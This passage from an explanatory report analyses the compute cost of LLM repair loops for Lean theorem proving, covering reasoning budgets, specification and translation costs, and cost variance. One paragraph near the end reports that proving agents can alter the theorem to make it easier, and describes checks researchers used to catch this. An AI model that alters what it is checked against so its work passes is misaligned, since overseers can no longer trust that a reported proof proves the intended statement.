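More reasoning per attempt could still be more cost-effective than more rounds. Raising Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens per attempt improved its results as much as doubling the number of rounds, at a significantly lower cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped benefiting at about 10,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on its low and high settings. A more careful attempt can therefore be worthwhile inside a repair loop as well as before one, but the useful amount of reasoning depends on the model.

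Some repair attempts addressed avoidable mistakes. Bad imports, including references to old or non-existent parts of Lean's library, caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the two Claude models. The prompt specified the correct version, so the Gemini models could have saved a round of repair by following it.

### The cost of a formal specification

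Running the checker is often a small part of the total computation. Li and colleagues found that checking proofs took negligible time compared with writing them. A failed check can still add a lot of computation because it leads to another model call. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), a simple repair loop proposed the same key change as a more capable agent, but each failed check took another full model call, and the loop completed the change only at the end of its budget.

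Writing the formal description is often the larger part of the work. For Blocksworld, someone has to define every action with its preconditions and effects, the starting arrangement, and the goal. The action rules can serve many problems. If writing them takes 100 times as much work as a first attempt (100*C*), that adds 0.1*C* per task when 1,000 tasks share the rules, but 100*C* when only one task uses them. A mathematical theorem usually needs its own formal statement, so less of the work can be shared.

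A model can write the formal statement, but it may translate the problem incorrectly. Lin and colleagues' translator succeeded on 228 of 300 competition problems, compared with 161 for an earlier one. If no one caught the bad translations, even a perfect prover could give a useful result on only 76% of the problems.

Mistranslations can also make a repair loop waste compute. Lin and colleagues report that, in a sample of unsolved statements from an existing Lean dataset, people judged over 80% to be mistranslated. Some mistranslated statements are false, so no proof exists and a loop will use its whole budget on each one. Checking the statement before trying to prove it would avoid this.

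Explanations can also help a model translate informal problems into formal ones. *FormalRx* (2026) compared detailed feedback on translations with a right-or-wrong verdict from another checker of similar precision. With eight tries in each round, the model had produced a correct translation for 42 of 100 problems before any feedback. After three rounds of revision, the total was 49 with detailed feedback and 44 with only the verdict. Neither checker is sound, because no formal test can establish what the writer of an informal problem meant.

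A proving agent can change the theorem to make it easier. Requena and colleagues therefore searched accepted proofs for placeholders and extra assumptions, then had another model check that the theorem was unchanged. Unlike Lean's exact check, the model's review can be wrong.

### Average cost and its spread

Requena and colleagues' agent cost an average of $12.60 per problem across all their benchmarks, including the problems it failed to solve. If PutnamBench problems cost about the average, each successful proof there cost about $23.

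Some theorems can take far longer to prove than average. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports solving times for the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, with a median of about an hour and a half and a mean of 5.4 hours. The shortest time was 30 minutes, and the longest was 34 hours, more than half of the total. On another problem, five rounds of repair produced a proof after ten independent attempts had failed, but one problem isn't enough to tell which method is more predictable.

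The starting draft also affects how long repair takes. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) took ten failed proofs of the same theorem and ran five repair loops from each, with up to 32 rounds per loop. Some drafts usually needed only a few rounds, but even loops from the same draft had different outcomes. The paper's proposed method keeps a revision only if a language model judges it more promising than the best proof so far, so that a bad repair doesn't become the starting point for the next one.

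Better memory may reduce the variation between runs. When Requena and colleagues let their agent keep short notes on what it had learned, it proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower total cost than when it reread its last five attempts. The variation between runs also halved, but they ran each version only twice, too few times to measure variation reliably.
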